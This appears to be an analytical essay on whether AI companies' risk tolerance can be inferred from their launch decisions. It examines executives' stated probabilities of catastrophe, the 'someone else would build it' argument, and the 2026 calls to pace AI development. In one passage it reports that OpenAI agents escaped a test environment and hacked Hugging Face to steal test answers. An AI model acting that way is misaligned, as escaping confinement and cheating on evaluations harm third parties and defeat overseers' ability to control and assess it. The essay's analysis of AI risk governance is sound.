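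If a developer declines to go ahead because of the risk, b must be less than p − q, an upper limit that launches alone cannot provide. If it launches a system it thinks adds one point of risk but refuses to launch a comparable system it thinks adds three, its b is between one and three points. More launches at one point each would not narrow that range.

### Beliefs that outsiders cannot observe

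To use the rule, an outsider needs to know the developer's own p and q. A company that launches a system may be tolerant of risk and well informed, or it may be cautious and badly mistaken. Even a long record of launches would not show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a goal plus a "planner", the process, biases included, that turns the goal into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation often won't be the right one. One of the simplest explanations of anybody's conduct is that they want to do exactly what they do and are perfectly good at it. And for every sensible explanation there is another, about equally simple,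 in which the person has the opposite goal and reliably acts against it. Watching for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves.

Inferring risk tolerance from behaviour requires assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions constantly, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. For AI companies, it is reasonable to assume that executives broadly try to get what they want, and that the estimates they use in internal decisions are close to what they believe. Researchers could then take p and q from board papers, internal risk assessments and emails, and each launch would put a minimum on b. These assumptions could be wrong in a particular case, but historians and courts routinely make similar ones.

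Motivated beliefs are harder to account for. One commenter on Gelman's post said that denial is common among people in dangerous jobs, and that feeling they need to keep the job can make it worse. AI executives' fortunes and reputations depend on continuing, so they may persuade themselves that p is low. A leader who says publicly that p is 25% has evidently not done much of this.

However, a leader can make a launch easier to accept by raising q without changing p. In the example above, raising q from 5% to 24% cuts the tolerance the launch requires from 20 percentage points to one. The belief that rivals will certainly build the same system is also hard to disprove, and more comfortable than believing that one's own company is the main source of danger. Outsiders should therefore examine how a developer estimated q at least as closely as they examine its p(doom). For example, they could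 check whether it has predicted its rivals' progress accurately.

### Statements made for an audience

Most of the available evidence about p comes from companies' public statements to investors, regulators and recruits. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how the companies' lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation in the offering documents.

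Whether a company has reason to overstate or understate danger depends on its audience. Lawyers drafting a prospectus want to mention any danger shareholders might later sue over, even one the executives think is remote. A sales team would rather reassure customers, while a recruiter who wants safety-minded researchers has a reason to stress the danger. Giving regulators a frightening account may help a company shape the rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. An outsider can't subtract a fixed amount of exaggeration from every statement, because some may be understatements.

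The warnings have a history that publicity alone does not explain. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* adds that Musk had been warning of existential risk for over a decade. This is good evidence that leaders believe there is a danger, but much weaker evidence for any number they put on it. A number deserves more weight if a leader gives the same one to audiences who would want to hear different things.

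### Changing measures and divided companies

A developer may also measure risk differently from one decision to the next. It might assess one model for help with biological weapons and the next for loss of control, or switch from total risk to marginal risk. Even if the measure stays the same, the risk accepted for each model can be much lower than the overall risk. A company that releases ten models, each with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, accepts a risk of nearly 10% overall.

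The assessment can also become more lenient while the official limit stays the same. Redwood Research's essay on safety budgets predicts that AI companies will impose a risk of AI takeover of about 10% or 20% a year, and argues that no government would knowingly permit that. It therefore concludes that if a law set a maximum and a company's assessment came in below it, the assessment would almost certainly be inaccurate.

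If companies publish their test results, analysts can correct for some of this by scoring old and new decisions on one scale. They can also check the direction of the changes. A company that honestly improved its measurements should sometimes find that a model is more dangerous than the old method indicated. If every revision clears the next model for release, the company is probably working toward a capability target rather than a fixed level of acceptable risk.

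A company's risk tolerance is also hard to infer from its behaviour because many people make its decisions. Gelman mocks the speed-limit study for assuming that states have values and for treating a legislative bargain as a measure of what the public wants. The federal limit of 55 miles per hour was introduced to save fuel, so a vote on it was never only about safety. A decision to release a model likewise involves revenue, staff morale and many other considerations besides safety.

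A group can also behave incoherently when each member is perfectly coherent. Imagine three directors who must choose between releasing a model, delaying it and cancelling it:

- The first wants the revenue and would choose release, then delay, then cancellation.
- The second wants more testing and would choose delay, then cancellation, then release.
- The third would rather cancel, but thinks a delay would only hand the lead to a careless rival, so she ranks release above delay.

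One majority prefers release to delay, another prefers delay to cancellation, and a third majority prefers cancellation to release. The outcome depends on which pair of options the chair puts to a vote first. To outsiders, the company would seem to have no coherent risk target, although every director has stable views about risk.

This matters less if the aim is to predict what the company will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that institutions have no states of mind, but an observer may be able to interpret their behaviour as choosing according to preferences. If a company keeps to the same limit after its chief executive and half its board have left, it has a risk target in every sense that matters to the public. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend their study similarly, arguing that states could have reversed their decisions if voters had disliked them, and none did. Inertia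 could also explain that, so a limit that survives pressure to change it is better evidence than one that nobody has challenged.

### Limits that leave no trace

A developer may sincerely refuse to add more than five percentage points of risk, but never have built a model that it thought added more than half a point. All its launches are then compatible with both a risk target and a capability target, just as a driver who would never exceed 90 miles per hour looks the same as one with no limit when both are stuck behind a lorry doing 50. In 2024, Trammell guessed that safety concerns were not yet restraining developers much. If so, most of their conduct up to then could not show which kind of target they had.

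A developer's preparations can still be evidence of a limit before that limit takes effect. A company that means to stop at some point needs tests that can detect when it has reached that point, staff with the authority to stop, and a plan for paying its bills afterwards. These cost money and, apart from publicity, are of little use to a company that intends to carry on regardless. A lack of restraint also becomes stronger evidence against a low limit as models become more dangerous. If developers believe that a single model adds several percentage points of risk and still launch it on schedule, they cannot be acting on a limit of half a point.

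Even then, there are few comparable decisions. Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied 21 states that made nearly the same choice in response to the same law, and their estimates for individual states still ranged from −$1.12 million to $9.71 million. They could not rule out that the spread was due to chance and that the underlying relationship between travel time and deaths was the same in all 21. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and every model differs from the last in its abilities, competitors and expected profits. Because b depends on those benefits, a developer with stable values would accept more risk for a system it expected to cure cancer than for a slightly better chatbot.

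New information can also make a consistent developer look erratic. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a guest who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves when the friend offers him tea or cocaine. His choices fail the usual test of consistency, but he has learned something about his friend from the offer. Similarly, a developer might halt after seeing what a rival's model can do because it now estimates the danger differently, even though its tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

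With so few cases, it is probably more useful to study individual decisions closely than to average across them. One of Gelman's commenters recommends case studies to labour economists because a statistical pattern can be consistent with a mechanism without showing that the mechanism exists. For an AI launch, the record might show who warned whom, what estimate they gave, and whether the company changed anything in response. But researchers also need to examine routine launches, because a study of only scandals and celebrated pauses could be as misleading as an average of only statistically significant results. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone averaged only the three states whose results were significant, the value of time saved per death was $2.31 million, compared with $1.14 million for all 21 states.

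### Observations that would separate the three readings

The speed-limit study also shows why simple comparisons can fail. In the raw data, speed was almost unrelated to deaths, presumably because people slow down when a road is dangerous. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found the connection only when they used the change in the law to isolate differences in speed not caused by drivers' own caution. A careful AI developer would also slow down when it saw danger, so its fastest periods might look no riskier than its slowest. The most useful observations therefore come from cases where one part of the developer's situation changes and the rest stays roughly the same.

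If a developer halted before any incident and gave up something valuable to do so, such as revenue or a lead over rivals, that would be strong evidence for a risk target. It would show that b was smaller than the marginal risk the developer saw, or that total risk had passed a fixed limit. A developer with a capability target would have kept going, and one that only reacted to events would have had no reason to stop. The sacrifice matters because a company may also stop when it is short of chips or when a training run is going badly. The training pauses of 2026 are the obvious candidates for this kind of halt.

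A developer's refusal to release a model when others had already released similar ones would be equally revealing. Their releases push q up towards p, so releasing another would add little risk. With p at 25% and q at 24%, a developer that refuses because of the risk must have a b below one percentage point, or a limit on total risk below 25%. Neither a capability target nor a habit of following rivals would explain the refusal. An outsider would still have to check that the developer was not avoiding lawsuits, hiding a disappointing product, or using the model internally to build the next one.

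A developer's decision about whether to continue can become informative when a rival pauses. Suppose again that p is 25% and q is 24%, and then the main rival stops. The developer now thinks that q is 5% and that p, with one fewer company racing, is 20%. Total risk has fallen, but the developer's marginal risk has risen from one point to 15. If it continues, it shows that it will tolerate at least 15 points, and it can no longer attribute most of the danger to others. If it stops, it may have a limit on marginal risk or may just be copying its rival, and we could tell which only from a record of its reasons. A developer that had been waiting because it would not accept a total risk above 22% could resume, but so could one that saw a chance to take the lead.

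The best way to distinguish a risk target from a capability target would be to observe a developer after a safety gain while competition stays unchanged. A developer with a risk target would raise its planned capability, while one with a capability target would not. The test fails if rivals speed up at the same time, because a developer that merely follows them would speed up too. Even with competition unchanged, faster development alone would not prove a risk target, as Trammell's example of a payoff-maximising lab shows. Many safety techniques also make a product more reliable and so more profitable, which gives any company a reason to expand. The evidence for a risk target would be much stronger if the developer's own risk estimate returned to about the same level after several safety gains of different sizes, and if the developer slowed down when a safety method worked less well than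 it had thought.

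## Probabilities of catastrophe stated by AI leaders and their staff

In interviews, reporters ask AI leaders for their p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some leaders give a percentage, while others say only that the risk is above zero. These answers are the closest public evidence of a developer's own p, the chance of catastrophe if the developer goes ahead.

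### Chief executives and their colleagues

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave one of the most widely quoted figures at an Axios event in Washington in September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Axios took the question to be about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei's wording is broader. In an essay four months later, he described several possible disasters, which Semafor lists as AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Because his two percentages add up to 100, they exclude a moderately good or bad future, so they look more like a rough impression than a worked-out forecast.

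Amodei's public estimate of the probability of catastrophe has hardly changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column gave it as 10–25% in 2025, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still quoted that range in September 2026. His advice, however, changed a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, but that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026 and companies now had to slow it.

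Repeating the same estimate isn't necessarily careless. A forecast about the whole future of AI already includes the progress the forecaster expects, so a more powerful model is a reason to revise it only if the model arrives earlier or behaves worse than expected. But Amodei reports that both have happened, so his estimate should have risen unless he also became more hopeful about how people would respond. He may have a newer figure that he hasn't published. The unchanged estimate also isn't evidence that he is aiming for a particular level of risk. He runs one company, and he would need control over the whole industry to hold the total risk at 25% by adjusting capability.

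Elon Musk's figure has been similarly stable. Axios reported in 2025 that he put the risk of AI destroying the world as high as 20%, and in September 2026 that he put it at around 20%. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said the outcome would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

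Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic even though the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He reasoned that the higher the risk, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. This is roughly the logic of a risk target, applied to humanity as a whole. It is less informative about Google, because the argument would hold even if only people outside the company acted to prevent a catastrophe.

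Sam Altman has tended to describe his worry in words rather than numbers. In June 2023 he said he lost most sleep over the hypothetical idea that launching ChatGPT had already been "something really bad", according to Fortune (2023). Windows Central covered another interview in which he called himself a little too optimistic by nature and assumed that people would figure the problem out. In 2026 he told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, as Tech Brew reports. In September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many respects and that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters". His tone has clearly varied, but without a number nobody can tell whether his estimate of the danger has changed.

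Demis Hassabis, like Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which implies only that the risk is above zero. In June 2026, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter about biological weapons made with AI's help. That August, Hassabis's colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said outright that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

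Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, was also unwilling to settle on a number fifteen years before Ibrahim. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching roughly human level. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he replied, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The exchange appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

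### Warnings from staff

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his resignation post brought the subject to a much wider public. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also complained that colleagues who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

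Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

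Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so nearly all of his 10% must come from systems that nobody has built yet. If the risk were spread evenly over time, it would be about 1% a year. That is a hundred times the US nuclear regulator's figure for damage to one reactor's core, which is a far less serious event.

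The two views are consistent, and together they show a weakness in judging risk one model at a time. Every model Anthropic releases today could meet a strict risk limit even as the company moves towards building one that would exceed it. A developer with a risk target would have to slow down before building that model unless its safety methods improved enough. Hubinger's estimate presumably reflects uncertainty about whether this will happen.

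The next prominent departure was that of David Robinson from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

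Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI is not holding risk steady, because failures that recur at the same rate and get larger do more expected harm each year. The company's reply doesn't settle the matter, because its safeguards could be improving while the risks from its models grow faster.

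These are personal views, not company forecasts, and neither Hubinger nor Coxon decides what Anthropic builds. People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of employees, so Hubinger's estimate is useful because he stayed.

### Different outcomes and different deadlines

The published percentages answer several different questions.

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
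| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future | Same | 46% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 5% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
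| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | The next decade | More than 10% |

Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, gave a probability for a ruined future that was more than double his probability for mass death. His ten-year period also starts when somebody builds the AI, whereas Hubinger's starts now. Christiano has since said that he sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That sounds more urgent, but it can't be directly compared with either of his earlier estimates.

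The details also change as people repeat the numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moves Hubinger's deadline from the next decade to 2030. Maxwell adds the condition "without proper safeguards", although his post as quoted had none. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asks which outcomes those are.

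Survey respondents all answer the same question, but the results still depend on who responds. The 5% in the table is the median from 1,321 researchers, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are likely to be more worried than most.

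The most detailed recent study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democracy.

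On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% without new precautions and 12% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The category covers misuse and accidents as well as AI systems that act against human wishes. For misalignment alone, which is closer to what worries Hubinger, the estimate was 9% with precautions, eight points lower than without them.

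Saeri and colleagues attach several caveats to these results, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of July 2026 introduced them with the words "The experts aren't hedging." The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different precautions. They also warn against combining the 24 probabilities as if they were independent.

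The study's 12% does not support the leaders' figures, because it concerns a much milder event. Amodei warned in his September essay that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would count as a catastrophe in the study even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition.

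Saeri and colleagues estimate the risk and then compare it with a standard, which the leaders don't do in their answers. They conclude that many systems of risk governance would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

### Sincere belief, promotion and uncertainty

Some critics don't believe the high estimates. They accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the largest companies. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that Hubinger's post came weeks before an Anthropic listing that could value the company at $2 trillion.

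Coxon does not fit this theory well. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that the executives who stayed are. Legg's answer and Musk's early warnings also came years before either man had a chatbot to sell. If Coxon and Marks are right about what senior people say in private, the probabilities stated in public may even be too low.

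A stated probability can be sincere but very imprecise. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, although he said in 2024 that he personally thought the existential threat was above 50%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in 2023 with an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%. Axios suggests that people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

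Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people take a percentage from a company's head of alignment science to be an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair criticism of the precision of such figures, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small, because an estimate of 0.1% has the same problem.

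This uncertainty makes a risk target hard to apply. Someone who cannot tell a 10% risk from a 40% risk cannot reliably stop at 15%, and would have to use capability thresholds instead.

### An estimate of risk is not an acceptable level of risk

Amodei's 25% is an estimate of the risk, and it might be far more than he finds acceptable. A surgeon can likewise tell a patient that an operation carries a 25% risk of death without considering that risk acceptable for surgery in general. She may be willing to operate only because the disease is likely to kill him anyway, and would refuse to fix a sore knee at a risk of 1%. In September 2026, Amodei told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), which suggests that he was not content with the risk.

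A single probability also doesn't show how much the risk depends on what people do. One leader might expect a 5% risk if companies coordinate and a 45% risk if they race, and think the two equally likely. Another might expect a 25% risk whatever anyone does. Both would answer "25%", but only the first would have a reason to work for coordination. *If Anyone Builds It*, which opposes building superintelligence, criticizes single p(doom) figures for this reason. Amodei (2026) made a similar objection in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of builders and governments change the odds.

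Neither Amodei nor Musk accompanied any of these figures with a probability at which he would stop. Amodei came closest to describing a limit when he argued for pacing, the industry's 2026 term for deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In his account, pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that companies should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all", and that control depends on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Pacing resembles a risk target because capability has to wait for safety, but it doesn't specify how much danger may remain once safety has caught up, which could be 0.1% or 10%.

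Ronacher (2026) notes in *P(doom)* that Altman and Musk said they wanted to pace too after Amodei's September essay. They may have reached the same view of the danger, or they may have been following a rival. Musk's earlier remark that he wanted to be alive to see the outcome, good or bad, is closer to what someone with a capability target would say. But the remark was offhand, and someone who thought he couldn't control the outcome could say the same.

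Those who name an acceptable level of risk tend to be critics. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. A leader who publicly accepted that limit while giving a p(doom) of 20% or 25% would have to explain why their company was still operating.

In June 2023 Altman said that he would not take OpenAI public any time soon, because a company developing superintelligence would probably make decisions that investors would "view very strangely". Staying private was a way to keep the option of stopping, but he did not say when he would use that option. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

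## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and keeps building needs a reason to think that stopping would not help. The usual reason is that rivals would build the same technology at nearly the same time, and less carefully. A responsible company that withdrew would lose its influence over the outcome and leave the danger at least as large. This argument can persuade even someone with no tolerance for added risk.

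### The same reasoning at three companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI acknowledged that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

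Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that they thought not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They hoped to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". This aim was more ambitious than the one in Altman's email, because Anthropic was supposed to make its rivals safer as well as be safer than they were.

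Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. When he announced xAI that July, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way.

Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Amodei left OpenAI to found his own company, and Musk set up a competitor to OpenAI, which he had helped to start. Each decision may have been sensible given the others, but together they turned a worry about one careless leader into a race between at least four companies.

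### What the argument assumes

An invented example illustrates the assumptions this argument needs. Suppose the existing companies' system would carry a 25% risk of catastrophe, a careful newcomer's would carry 15%, the newcomer has a 30% chance of finishing first, and only the first system finished affects the risk. By entering, the newcomer cuts the total risk from 25% to 22%.

The gain disappears if others might not have built the system. If there is a 40% chance that nobody else would, the risk without the newcomer is 15%, and its entry raises the total to about 19%. There is also no gain if the newcomer's system is as dangerous as everyone else's. If the newcomer's arrival makes all the companies hurry, so that every system becomes four percentage points riskier, the total rises to 26%, even though the newcomer's system is still the safest.

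The assumption about timing has the best support of these, at least for a single company today. In the summer of 2026, the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. If Anthropic had closed that spring, someone else would probably have had a comparable model within months.

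This is much less clearly true of the leading American companies as a group. For each company, the "someone else" is mostly the other companies making the same argument. If they all slowed down together, the next developers would mainly be Chinese, and Amodei treats the American lead over them as the time that companies in democracies have available to slow down. By his account, no single company can safely use that time alone.

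The claim to be safer is harder to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began with the idea that it would be more careful than other builders, and they cannot all be right. Some of their staff doubt that any company is careful enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

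The argument could survive these criticisms because it requires only that a company be safer than its rivals. But the company must be safer by enough to outweigh the harm of adding another competitor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Amodei wrote that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. That is a good rule for managing danger, but it weakens the case that any one company is much safer than the rest.

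The assumption that a new entrant doesn't speed up its rivals looks false. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute leaps in the technology partly to competition. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis described this effect on Google DeepMind, which had seemed to lag OpenAI a year earlier. According to the Forum's transcript, he said the company had to recover the "intensity and focus" of a startup to catch up, and was now putting its models into products more and more quickly. By then OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own.

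Anthropic evidently worries about speeding up its rivals too. In the autumn it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examine how far AI was accelerating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy can keep technical methods from rivals, but they will still learn when Anthropic has a better model or is winning their customers. The hoped-for race to the top also depends on rivals watching Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards, and rivals watching that closely will presumably respond to its models as well.

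Nobody has measured how much faster the industry moves because of any one company, so a careful developer may do more good than harm. But its leaders are poorly placed to judge this, because they would find it hard to conclude that their life's work had made things worse.

### How total risk can rise while every company keeps to its limit

Every leader might accept the argument and limit only the risk that their own company adds. If the danger comes from the world's most capable system, and two companies are tied for the lead, either could stop without reducing the danger much. Each company's marginal risk is then close to zero, whether the total is 5%, 25% or 60%, so even a company that refused to add any risk could keep building.

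A limit on marginal risk can also fail when each company's system is a separate danger. If four companies' systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 34%. Each company adds 7.3 percentage points, which is the 10% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe multiplied by the 73% chance that the other three do not.

Now suppose that each system carries a 46% risk instead. The total risk is 91%, yet each company adds only 7.2 points, because one of the others would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. A limit of 7.5 added points per company permits both situations. If the companies moved gradually and in step from one situation to the other, they would exceed the limit on the way, since each company adds more than ten points when every system carries a 25% risk. But a company that takes its rivals' next systems as given and compares only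 the final outcomes would not notice this.

A limit on total risk would not have this flaw, but it would require a company to stop because of what others were doing. A company could also compare its plans with what would happen if it slowed down and its rivals responded, rather than if it stopped and everyone else went on. If its rivals would slow down too, the baseline risk is much lower than the company has been assuming.

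### Calls to slow down together in 2026

Leaders who sincerely believe rivals leave them no choice should be willing to slow down if those rivals would do the same. In 2026, several said they were willing.

At Davos, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would take some coordination. He expected AGI in five to ten years, while Amodei expected it in perhaps one or two. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to it. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between "me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them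 could work that out.

In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, staff from several companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab.

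The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an OpenAI statement that also places the need to pace "at some point in the future". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. Some individuals went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

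The appeal to competitive pressure is somewhat circular, because the signatories' employers were describing pressure that they exert on one another. The pressure on OpenAI comes largely from Anthropic and Google, and the pressure on Anthropic comes largely from OpenAI and Google. The pressure is still real for each company, but a few companies could remove much of it by agreeing among themselves.

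Amodei proposed how to begin in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking has a precedent, in supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.
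- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. Inspectors do not slow development by themselves, but a company could trust a rival's promise to slow down if inspectors inside that rival were checking.

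*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed about the need to pace, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a listing is costly, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a post on X, but a company can do it without delaying its next model.

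These endorsements also weakened the excuse each company had relied on. A leader who believes rivals will race whatever he does can reason that stopping achieves nothing. Once those rivals have all said they want to slow down, he can keep making that argument only if he believes that they are insincere or that no workable agreement is possible.

### The objection that companies are already free to slow down

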